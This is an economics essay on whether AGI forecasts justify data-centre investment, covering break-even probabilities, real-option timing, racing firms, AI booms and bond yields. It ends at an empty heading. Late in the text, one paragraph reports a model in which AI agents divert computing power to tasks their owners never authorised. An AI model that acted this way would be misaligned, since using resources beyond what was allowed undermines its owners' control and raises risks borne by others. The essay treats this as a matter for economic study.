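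By June 2026 he had raised the total to 125 gigawatts within two to three years, at a cost of $8 trillion to $12 trillion. He called these plans "verbal promises" in his interview with Masters of Scale. He thought they would require close to $1 trillion of profit and, at best, $4 trillion of extra revenue. Yet he expected the spending to work out well for at least half of the companies involved. These views are compatible because the next data centre can be a good investment even if the plans as a whole are unaffordable.

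### Why one rack can pay for itself in a year

The one-year payback figure is based on a rack cost of about $4.5 million and October 2025 list rents of at least $6.6 million a year. Krishna calculated what a very large fleet would need to earn, and Carpinelli and colleagues what one more rack could earn during a shortage of racks.

Their rents could not hold for a fleet of Krishna's size. They put a rack's electricity at $105,000 a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is enough to run about 150 kilowatts continuously, so a gigawatt would power nearly 6,700 racks. These would cost about $30 billion, well under half of Krishna's figure, so the two calculations also differ on cost. But 100 gigawatts would power about 670,000 racks, and renting them all at the lower list price would cost customers $4.4 trillion a year. Western AI revenue is now roughly $200 billion a year,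 according to *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, a venture capital investor's column in The Business Times. Demand would have to grow about 22-fold, with no fall in price, for the racks to pay for themselves in one year.

Running costs are also in dispute. Carpinelli and colleagues put them at $190,000 a year for each rack, but acknowledge that this excludes company overheads and the software for renting the machines out. Their rent figure also excludes charges for storage and networking, which would add to the owner's income. The Business Times reports that operating costs other than depreciation are about twice as large as depreciation at Amazon's cloud business. At that ratio, a $4.5 million rack written off over six years would have other operating costs of $1.5 million a year, about eight times the $190,000 estimate.

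Even with the higher costs, the rack pays for itself within a year at full list rent. At a quarter of that rent, the higher costs stretch the payback from about three years to 29. Amazon's ratio includes sales staff and support that a firm renting a whole building to one customer can mostly do without, so the actual costs for AI racks are probably between the lower and higher estimates.

### The break-even formula

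Suppose an investment costs *I*. Over its life it brings in *V*₀ without AGI and *V*₁ with AGI, both after running costs and in today's money. If the chance of AGI is *p*, the expected profit is

*p* *V*₁ + (1 − *p*) *V*₀ − *I*.

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p*\* = (*I* − *V*₀) / (*V*₁ − *V*₀).

The numerator is the owner's loss without AGI, and the denominator is how much more the investment brings in with AGI than without it. If *V*₀ is above *I*, the investment pays without AGI, and the owner doesn't need the forecast. If both *V*₀ and *V*₁ are below *I*, no probability of AGI is high enough to justify the investment.

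For an investment that costs 100, the break-even probabilities are:

| Recovered without AGI | Worth 200 with AGI | Worth 500 with AGI | Worth 1,000 with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 75 | 20% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 25 | 43% | 15.8% | 7.7% |

In the middle column, an owner who would recover 95 without AGI should build at almost any published forecast, whether the chance is put at 2% or 60%. Even Krishna's upper figure of 1%, if it applied to this question, would fall just short of break-even. An owner who would recover 75 needs a probability of 5.9%, which is almost exactly the five-year chance given by a typical LEAP expert. An owner who would recover only 25 needs 15.8%, and the decision then depends on which forecaster the owner believes.

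How much the AGI forecast matters therefore depends on ordinary AI revenue. In the case where the owner recovers 75, raising the chance of AGI from 6% to 7% adds about 4.3 to the expected value. A 6% rise in ordinary revenue would add as much, and ordinary revenue is much easier to research than the date of AGI.

The break-even probability can also change quickly. With the high running costs, a 10% discount rate and a six-year life, a rack has a *V*₀ of 95 if the owner collects about 37% of the lower list rent, 75 at 34%, and 25 at 27%. A fall in rent from 37% to 27% of list therefore raises the break-even probability from 1.2% to 15.8%. With the low running costs, the same three values of *V*₀ correspond to 18%, 15% and 7% of list.

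Current rents may also overstate *V*₀, because investors fund much of the laboratories' compute, and some of them are counting on AGI. The Business Times notes that Anthropic raised another $26 billion from partners including Google and Nvidia alongside its share listing, which makes it harder to separate customers' demand from money circulating within the industry. If AGI fails to appear, investors may stop paying for some of this compute. An owner who would recover 95 at today's rents might then recover only 75, which is the value to use for *V*₀.

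For the big cloud companies, another adjustment lowers the break-even probability. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes part of their spending as defensive, since a company that doesn't build may lose existing customers. If a company would lose business worth 10 by staying out, building is worth 10 more in either outcome. With *V*₀ at 75 and *V*₁ at 500, the break-even probability falls from 5.9% to 3.5%. But defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

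### What AGI would be worth to the owner

The figure of 500 is generous because it effectively relies on the assumptions that AGI already exists when the data centre opens, that customers pay for it immediately, and that the owner keeps the proceeds. AGI that arrives after the owner has scrapped the chips adds nothing to their value, and AGI that arrives in the chips' last month of use adds almost nothing, although it still counts in full towards a five-year probability.

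Take the owner who recovers 75 without AGI. A *V*₁ of 500 means AGI brings an extra 425, or 85 a year over five years, ignoring discounting. The table applies some invented but unremarkable setbacks one after another:

| Each row adds to the ones above | Extra value from AGI | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| AGI pays from the first day | 425 | 5.9% |
| AGI arrives after two years | 255 | 9.8% |
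| Customers take another year to adopt it | 170 | 15% |
| Competition halves the extra income | 85 | 29% |
| A new tax takes 30% of the rest | 60 | 42% |

The first two setbacks matter much less for the building than for the chips. A year may also be optimistic for adoption. In a discussion reported in Outlook Business' *Nikhil Kamath Asks the People Building AI In San Francisco*, Akshay Kothari, a co-founder of the software company Notion, said most people outside Silicon Valley still use AI "as a better search tool". He also cited a finding that the top 1% of companies spend ten times as much on AI as the top 10%.

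Competition could easily take more than half. Business Chief reports that Krishna, asked about OpenAI's plans, attributed them to a belief that one company will get the entire market. If several companies each count the whole market in their own *V*₁, at most one of them can be right. AGI could even make an old data centre worth less than it was before, if it quickly helped engineers design much better chips.

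Taxes are likely to be highest in the scenario where AI profits are highest. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an AI boom so large that it displaces ordinary investors' consumption, and finds that the case for government transfers becomes compelling once growth is fast enough to outweigh their economic costs. The owners of AI capital would be the obvious people to tax to fund those transfers.

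Expropriation is worse for the owner than a tax on the gains because it also takes the ordinary income. Adding a one-in-five chance that a government seizes the data centre without compensation after AGI arrives raises the break-even probability in the last row from 42% to about 77%.

An owner who faced all of these setbacks could not justify the data centre even at the 68% probability that Amodei's odds imply. If the owner recovered 95 without AGI, and AGI brought the same extra income, the setbacks would raise the break-even probability to only about 17%.

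### What money is worth after AGI

The calculation so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an investor with or without AGI. It could be worth less after AGI if goods became so cheap that extra wealth made little difference, or more if AGI took away the investor's salary and left investments as the only income.

To allow for this, let a dollar with AGI be worth *m* times as much to the investor as a dollar without it. The break-even probability becomes

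*p*\* = (*I* − *V*₀) / [(*I* − *V*₀) + *m*(*V*₁ − *I*)].

If *V*₀ is 75 and *V*₁ is 500, the break-even probability rises from 5.9% to 20% when *m* is one quarter, and falls to 1.5% when *m* is four.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, presents a case for a high *m* in a paper that AI generated, except for the preface. In the paper's model, people can't buy shares in privately held AI capital, so they pay extra for listed AI stocks as insurance against a boom that leaves them behind. Wachter and Wachter's model is less encouraging for AI investors, because uncertainty around AI makes shares riskier and investors demand about three percentage points more return a year for holding them.

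The right *m* differs from person to person. An accountant who expects to lose her job to AGI has a good reason to own some AI shares even at a price that looks too high, while a founder whose wealth is already in an AI company has a reason to own fewer. A large company has both kinds of shareholder, so it may as well use an *m* of one and let shareholders adjust their own holdings.

### How much to stake

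A bet can have a high expected profit and still be a terrible place to put most of one's money. Suppose a bet has a 5% chance of paying 30 to 1 and otherwise loses the whole stake. The expected profit is 55 cents per dollar staked, but a person who stakes everything has a 95% chance of ending up with nothing.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many such bets. For a bet that pays *b* to 1, it is

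stake = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

With a payoff of 30 to 1, wealth grows fastest in the long run if the investor stakes 1.8% of it on each bet when the chance of winning is 5%, or 48% when the chance is 50%. At a 5% chance, anyone who regularly stakes more than about 4% will see their wealth shrink in the long run, even though every bet has a positive expected profit.

A data centre usually keeps some value even if AGI doesn't arrive. If the investor loses only a fraction *a* of the stake, the formula becomes *p*/*a* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. An investment of 100 that returns 500 with AGI and 75 without it has an *a* of 0.25 and a *b* of 4. The formula gives a stake of 0.5% of wealth at a 6% chance of AGI, which is just above break-even, and 17.5% at a 10% chance. If the investment would return only 25 without AGI, the stake at a 10% chance is zero.

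So a disagreement of four percentage points, which is small for AGI forecasts, can change the best stake 35-fold. Kelly's formula also assumes that the investor knows the true probability. Nobody does here, so the usual remedy is to stake well below what the formula gives.

Investors can spread this risk by putting money into other industries, but buying many data centres doesn't spread it much, because the same disappointment about AGI would hurt them all. A pension fund with 2% of its assets in a company can tolerate that company gambling everything on AGI, but the company's lenders, its employees and a founder whose whole fortune is in its shares can't.

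### Does the spending need AGI?

In October 2025, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments now being proposed." He was referring to talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres over the coming decade. He made a partial exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought were increasingly trying to earn money from existing models, and named Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave as the companies committing fully to the expansion.

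Cahn also imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that rises with total data-centre spending, and contrasted it with scientists' falling estimates. But spending alone can't reveal that probability, because companies that need very different chances of AGI to break even might build identical data centres. A company that expects to recover 95% of its spending without AGI needs a 1.2% chance of AGI, while one that expects to recover 25% needs a 15.8% chance. Spending can also rise because companies expect more ordinary revenue, even if nobody's view of AGI changes.

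The combined ordinary revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown nearly eightfold in about a year, from AI that still falls well short of LEAP's definition of AGI. Cahn put ChatGPT at over $12 billion a year and Anthropic at over $5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports from a company filing that Anthropic was at about $81 billion a year by 31 October 2026. OpenAI is at about $50 billion.

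Cahn updated his calculation in *AI's $1.5T Question* (July 2026) and acknowledged that AI coding had made the path to revenue clearer. He doubled the year's data-centre capex of about $750 billion to leave a 50% margin for the cloud company and the AI company together. The resulting $1.5 trillion is what customers must pay over the life of that year's equipment. The total for everything built since ChatGPT appeared is about $3 trillion.

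$3 trillion over six years is $500 billion a year, or two and a half times current Western AI revenue. AI companies have recently increased their revenue by a larger multiple than that in a single year, so Cahn's original claim looks too strong for the data centres that companies have already built.

Cahn's revenue requirement is harder to dismiss if AI spending continues. At $750 billion a year for many years, his method requires $1.5 trillion of revenue every year. The Business Times gets $6 trillion from the same spending by adding Amazon's running costs, a 25% operating margin for the cloud companies and a 50% gross margin for the companies that sell AI to end users. Replacing Amazon's running costs with the figure from Carpinelli and colleagues, about a quarter of depreciation, lowers the requirement to $2.5 trillion.

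| Method | Revenue needed each year | Compared with today | Growth needed each year for seven years | Monthly cost per knowledge worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion | 7.5 times | 33% | $156 |
| The Business Times, with low running costs | $2.5 trillion | 12.5 times | 43% | $260 |
| The Business Times | $6 trillion | 30 times | 63% | $625 |

The last column divides the revenue among the world's roughly 800 million knowledge workers. A standard business subscription to Claude or ChatGPT lists at $20 to $25 a month, and premium ones cost about $100, so even Cahn's total looks out of reach if companies charge a flat fee per user. But heavy users increasingly pay by the amount of computing they use, and the median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth a day at list prices.

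The Business Times also doubts that replacing office work will fill the gap. It cites a Bank of America estimate that by 2030 AI agents will do a tenth of the work in seven white-collar functions, worth about $1.9 trillion a year. The companies selling the agents would keep only about 8% of that, or $155 billion. Western AI revenue already exceeds $155 billion, though it includes many products besides these agents. The column concludes that AI must do things it can't do today, such as finding better cancer treatments. That is a weaker requirement than AGI. A system that was excellent at drug discovery but useless at accounting would fail LEAP's test, yet it could still create demand for many data centres. Its income would belong in *V*₀, which covers every future without AGI, including those in which AI improves a great deal.

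Recent revenue figures give some support to both sides. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment. But according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile blog's account of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November, and was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter.

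Cahn's claim is strongest for the plans he originally applied it to. At Krishna's figure of $80 billion per gigawatt, 100 to 250 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion to $20 trillion. Doubling that, as Cahn does, and spreading it over six years gives $2.7 trillion to $6.7 trillion of revenue a year. Reaching that would take either AGI or sustained growth that no industry has achieved starting from this size. But most of this capacity is only proposed, and a company that hasn't signed contracts can wait to see whether the revenue arrives.

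## Building now, waiting or building in stages

A company whose only chance to build is now can rely on the break-even probability. Most companies can wait until they know more about AGI and ordinary demand for AI. For them, building now makes sense only if it would earn more than waiting, so even a profitable project may be better delayed.

### Why a profit isn't enough

Take a data centre that costs 100 to build. It will be worth 300 if AGI is near, which has a 20% chance, and 60 if it isn't. Ignoring discounting, the expected profit from building now is

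0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 60 − 100 = 8.

Now suppose the company can wait for news that settles whether AGI is near, and loses nothing by starting late. It builds only if the news is good, so its expected profit is

0.2 × (300 − 100) = 40.

Waiting is worth 32 more because it spares the company an 80% chance of losing 40 on a data centre that it can't unbuild.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, turned this reasoning into a general rule. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a company should make an irreversible investment only if

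cost of delay > chance that news will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake.

In the example, delay is costly only if AGI comes and the company opens late. If lateness then costs *L*, building now wins when 0.2 × *L* is more than 0.8 × 40, so *L* must be more than 160. Lateness would have to destroy over half of the data centre's value. For any chance of AGI *p*, the condition is *p* > 40/(40 + *L*):

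| Cost of lateness if AGI comes | Chance of AGI needed to justify building now |
|---|---|
| 40 | 50% |
| 80 | 33% |
| 160 | 20% |
| 200 or more | 17% |

At 200, a late data centre makes no profit even with AGI. Waiting is then worthless, and the ordinary break-even probability applies.

Bernanke's 1983 version is known for its "bad news principle". *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) restates it as the claim that the choice between investing now and waiting depends on how bad the bad news could be, not on how good the good news could be. The company collects the profits that follow good news under either plan, so they don't affect the choice. If the data centre were worth 1,000 with AGI instead of 300, building now would still be the better choice only if being late cost more than 160. If the data centre were worth 90 without AGI instead of 60, that threshold would fall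 to 40.

The size of the AGI prize still matters indirectly, because being late probably costs more when the prize is bigger. A loss of 160 is 53% of the value of a data centre worth 300, but 16% of the value of one worth 1,000.

Waiting can be right even when it means giving up income. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The company should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

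News about AI rarely arrives all at once, so a model in which a project's value keeps changing may fit better. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved that case and found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), gave the first detailed textbook account of this approach. In Pindyck's version, the project's value must reach β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

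β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate, σ is how much the project's value varies in a year, and δ is the share of that value that a year's wait costs, through missed income or new competition. With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives:

| Yearly variation in value | Yearly cost of waiting | Value needed per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | $2.00 |
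| 30% | 4% | $2.76 |
| 20% | 20% | $1.12 |
| 50% | 20% | $1.71 |

The factor of two therefore depends on a low cost of waiting. Waiting may be expensive during a chip shortage, because today's rents might not last. The formula also assumes that value changes smoothly and that the opportunity never expires, and AGI may violate both assumptions.

### Building in stages

The company can also split the project. Suppose land and power cost 20 and chips cost 80. The company buys the land and power now, and buys the chips only after good news. Its expected profit is

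−20 + 0.2 × (300 − 80) = 24.

Building in stages is better than building everything now, however much opening late would cost. Both plans open on time, but staging avoids spending another 80 to finish a data centre worth only 60. Staging is better than waiting only if opening late would cost more than 80.

The best plan changes with the forecast:

| Chance of AGI | Build now | Build in stages | Wait, if lateness is free | Staging beats waiting if lateness costs more than |
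|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (typical LEAP expert) | −26 | −7 | 12 | Never |
| 20% | 8 | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| 68% (Amodei's odds) | 123 | 130 | 136 | 9 |

At 6%, the company shouldn't even buy the land. But that conclusion depends on the data centre losing 40 without AGI. If ordinary revenue covered the full cost, the company would have no reason to wait for news about AGI.

The value of 24 assumes that the land and power are worthless after bad news. If the company could sell them for 10, staging would be worth 32. Real projects often have more than two stages. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* considers projects that earn nothing until complete but whose owners can change the pace of spending as news arrives. An appraisal that assumes a fixed spending schedule is a poor guide to such projects.

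### Whether the news comes in time

These results depend above all on the news arriving before the company has to order chips. A vote by the LEAP panel that AGI exists would probably come too late. The company would have to act on earlier signs, such as AI completing month-long projects on its own, which could be misleading.

If a sign is right 80% of the time, whether or not AGI is near, free waiting is worth about 26 instead of 40, and staging is worth 12 instead of 24. If the sign is right less than about 73% of the time, a company that has bought the land should buy the chips whatever the sign shows, so staging is worth the same 8 as building now.

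Bernanke also points out that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if nothing will reduce it soon. An investor who expects to be just as unsure about AGI in two years gains nothing by waiting until then to find out.

Two investors with the same odds can also differ in how much they expect to learn. Bernanke compares a belief to an urn of marbles, to which the investor adds a white marble after each piece of good news and a black one after bad news. An investor with one white marble among five and an investor with 20 among 100 both put the chance of AGI at 20%. One piece of good news raises the first investor's estimate to 33%, but the second's only to 21%. Investors whose estimates would barely change with more news have little reason to wait for it.

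Chips ordered after good news still take one to two years to arrive and start work. If that delay costs more than 80 when AGI comes, building everything now is better than building in stages. Long construction times can also reverse the usual effect of uncertainty. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick, but when construction is slow enough, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that with a long enough construction time and no discounting, the best plan is the same as it would be without uncertainty.

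### Queues for power and chips

The delay in getting power is the best reason to start early. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that new gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive. A company that waited until the end of 2028 for news about AGI before ordering a turbine would get it between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035.

However, a queue for turbines is a reason to join the queue now, not to buy chips now. Joining costs little compared with building, so many queued projects may never go ahead. Texas has roughly 100 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity, but in 2025 its grid operator forecast that AI and cryptocurrency data centres would add only 33 gigawatts of demand by 2031.

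Power companies must also decide whether to build now or wait. Crosier and colleagues give three reasons why they may build too little: future data-centre demand is uncertain, projects can run into trouble, and each new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centres. Its July 2026 auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply for 2028–29.

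Fear of higher electricity prices is a weaker reason to hurry. In Crosier and colleagues' model of Texas, the wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour over ten years if supply doesn't grow at all. An AI rack that draws 150 kilowatts would then cost about $39,000 more a year to run. Such a rack rents for at least $6.6 million a year by Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, so its owner would lose far more money by having no power than by paying double for it.

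The queue for chips doesn't clearly favor ordering early. Bernanke's model assumes that a project never gets cheaper with time, but computing does. If the chips in the example cost 60 instead of 80 by the time the news arrives, staging is worth 28. In a severe shortage, though, the price might not fall, and a company without an order might get no chips at all.

### Fear of a rival's lead

Rivals can make waiting expensive even if nothing else does. Suppose two companies are each considering the same data centre. If AGI comes and they open together, each data centre is worth 300. If only one has built early, it takes 180 of the other's value. The table gives one company's expected profit:

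| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds now | 44 | 8 |
| Company waits | 40 | 4 |

Each company earns more by building now, whatever its rival does. But when both build, neither gains a lead, and each earns 8 instead of the 40 it would earn if both waited.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds the same pattern in a model of research speed. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The common rule leaves each laboratory's chance of winning unchanged. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan assumed the racing speed and set the laboratories' desire to win at the strength needed to produce it, rather than measuring that desire.

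It is doubtful that a lead is worth 180. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that customers pay for how good a model is compared with its rivals, so each advance by one company reduces the value of what the others have already built. That puts pressure on companies to build early, but an early builder can also lose its advantage quickly. A lead lasts longer if user feedback improves the product faster than old data loses its value, in which case one company may end up with the whole market.

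*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares AI spending to an educational arms race. In many versions of its model, companies invest as much as they can to stay ahead, and most of them don't get their money back.

The prospect of a glut could stop the race. If both companies build and AGI doesn't come, competition might cut the value of each data centre from 60 to 40. A company that builds alongside its rival would then lose 8 on average, while one that waits would still earn 4. Building in stages could also help. If both companies secure land and power but delay buying chips, each earns 24, and neither gains a lead by buying chips early as long as the other can get them quickly after the news.

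### Learning from pilots

Companies can learn some skills only by operating AI, which is another argument for starting early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) examines this argument in the case of companies deciding whether to deploy AI fully in their own business, run a pilot or wait.

Full deployment earns income immediately, but the system captures only part of any later improvement in AI, because upgrading it means redoing much of the work. A pilot earns no income but builds skills that the company can use later. Waiting costs nothing and teaches the company nothing. In Tewari's illustrative examples, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12:

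| Expected future AI capability (today = 1) | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can make companies commit later because it can add more to the value of a pilot than to the value of deploying. For example, when the system captures only 20% of improvements, raising expected capability from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying and 0.61 to the value of a pilot.

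The case for pilots depends heavily on the assumption that a company learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment. If it learned the same amount from both, the pilot in the second row would be worth about −0.045, and waiting would be best. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI, and presents the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates.

How much an early investment benefits from later improvements also matters for data centres. A building with a power connection can house newer chips, so it benefits from much of the improvement in hardware. Chips that have already been bought can run better software but do not benefit from better chip designs, which is a reason to buy chips last.

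The model also suggests a risk to data-centre owners' income. If AI improves so fast that customers prefer pilot projects, large orders will lag behind the technology. Some customers might even hold off if AGI seemed close.

Tewari's case for pilots applies less well here. The owner of a small data centre can learn from it about cooling, maintenance and customers, but not about when AGI will arrive. By Tewari's rule, a pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs. In the data-centre example, a trial that raised the value of the full site by 30 if AGI came would be worth at most 6. A company could also learn many of the same skills on rented computers. The model also leaves out borrowing and construction time, and includes rivals only as a fixed cost of delay.

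### What over-optimism can leave behind

If investors pay too much for AI, they may still finance something that lasts. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes how this could happen:

1. AI capital takes over some of the work that people do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer.
2. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping. The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them.
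3. Investors with accurate beliefs never lift the economy from the low level to the high one, because the prices that would encourage enough building aren't justified while capital is scarce.
4. If investors overestimate the return on AI capital, its price rises and companies build more.
5. Actual returns disappoint, and the optimism fades. If the economy has already crossed the threshold, prices fall but the larger capital stock remains. If it hasn't, capital shrinks back to the low level.

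Optimism therefore has to be strong enough to start the boom and last long enough to carry it past the threshold. In the model, the extra return that investors expect fades as

*x*₀ / (1 + *ht*),

where *x*₀ is the extra return they expect at the start, *h* is how fast they learn and *t* is time in years. If they start by expecting an extra 4% a year and *h* is 0.5, they expect an extra 2% after two years and 1% after six. Faster learning makes the boom more likely to fail.

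Investors consume less while they build, and they lose money when prices fall. If the boom succeeds, owners of capital as a group end up richer than they started, though someone who bought at the peak may not. Workers receive a smaller share of income but higher wages. Even if the boom fails, wages don't fall below their starting level.

That last result is too reassuring because the model has no borrowing, so a crash in it can't cause bankruptcies or a banking crisis. Caballero also doesn't estimate the threshold, and uses the numerical example only as an illustration.

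In the model, the capital stock lasts because companies find it worthwhile to keep replacing what wears out. A boom that only filled data centres with short-lived chips would soon leave little behind. The optimism could come from exaggerated hopes for AGI, but the model doesn't require AGI to arrive.

### The private and the social case

Society should apply Bernanke's rule to different costs and benefits than a company would, because the 180 that one company takes from its rival is not a gain to society. In the example, when both companies race, each gives up 32 of expected profit. Society gains from the race only if opening each data centre early is worth more than 160 to customers when AGI comes. It might be worth that much if competition left customers with most of the gains from AGI.

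Early building can also create risks that the builder doesn't bear. In the main case, Gan assumes that racing laboratories have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and calculates that a common rule would cut this to about 4%. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the result shows how much a common rule could matter rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) applies the same idea to investment in AI capacity. In its model, AI agents divert some computing power to tasks that their owners didn't authorise, and more diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each investor ignores its own small effect on that chance, so companies can build too much. But in an example with two industries, they build too little in one of them. Adding AI capacity there raises prices in the other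 industry, which makes useful work more rewarding for its AI agents and reduces diversion overall. For the simpler, one-industry model, Pinter took plausible values from AI models, and these values suggest little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, especially because it comes from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

Other people also bear some of the ordinary costs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the capital, engineers, electricity, water and land that go into AI aren't available for other uses. Companies pay for most of these resources, but not always for the effect of their demand on prices. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in its December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. Households pay part of those costs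 whether or not AGI arrives.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites railways as an example of infrastructure that can benefit society even when investors overpay for it. The comparison suits power plants and grid connections better than chips, because a factory could still use a data centre's power supply decades after the original owner went bankrupt.

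## What bond yields and company spending imply

An investor who distrusts AGI forecasts can look instead at what other people do with their money. Savers and companies should both behave differently if they expect AGI, so interest rates and capital spending might show how likely they think it is. Interest rates suggest that few investors are confident of explosive growth soon, but companies are spending as if AI had nearly tripled the productivity of their equipment. Both findings can be true, because many things besides belief in AGI affect interest rates and spending.

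### Why expecting AGI might raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to die before then. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth might raise them while extinction would make shares worthless.

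If growth is uncertain but follows a standard bell-shaped pattern, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − *v*/(2*σ*²).

Here *ρ* is how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. The expected yearly growth of consumption is *g*, and *v* is its variance. *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* to 1% and *σ* to 1, and leave out risk. Growth of 1% a year then gives an interest rate of 2%, which is close to normal, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 2% chance of extinction each year would add about two percentage points to *ρ*, and so to the interest rate.

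Economists usually put *σ* somewhere between 0.2 and 2. With a *σ* of 2, growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 16%, still far above recent experience. Uncertainty about future income lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution, but in normal times the effect is tiny. With a *σ* of 1, growth that typically varies by two percentage points a year lowers the rate by 0.02 points. The variation would have to be about 45 points to cancel out the effect of ten points of extra growth.

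Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. They found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth. These bonds are fairly new and the periods overlap, so there are few independent observations. Chow and colleagues also found the same link in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries.

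### What a small probability does to a bond

The 31% figure applies only if investors are certain of fast growth. Suppose instead there is a chance *p* that after five years growth jumps from 1% to 30% a year, and otherwise stays at 1%. If the jump happens, people will be so rich in 30 years that an extra dollar will be worth less than a thousandth as much to them as it would be without the jump. The price of a 30-year bond today therefore falls by about a fraction *p*, and its yearly yield rises by roughly −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

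| Chance that growth jumps after five years | Rise in 30-year real yield if growth jumps to 30% | Rise if growth jumps to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.02 points |
| 6% (typical LEAP expert on AGI) | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 68% (Amodei's odds) | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |

Even if AGI led straight to 30% growth, the effect on bond yields would be too small to distinguish from normal market fluctuations at the typical LEAP expert's odds, though it should be obvious at Amodei's.

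In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that investors weren't strongly confident of 30% growth soon, and added that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. He thought companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably pushing rates up as well. If so, a small rise in rates could come from the construction boom rather than from beliefs about what AGI will do.

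In the forum post that first presented the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave two possible reasons for low long-term rates: either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it. The table suggests that investors might instead give AGI a 10% chance within five years, or expect AGI but doubt that it will make the economy grow by 30% a year. Either belief could matter a great deal to a data-centre owner while barely affecting bonds.

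The argument also depends on extra income becoming less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong. If people care only about keeping up with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI brings new goods, such as life-extending treatments, people might want to save as much as ever for them. The prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates in both cases.

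### Yields around new AI models

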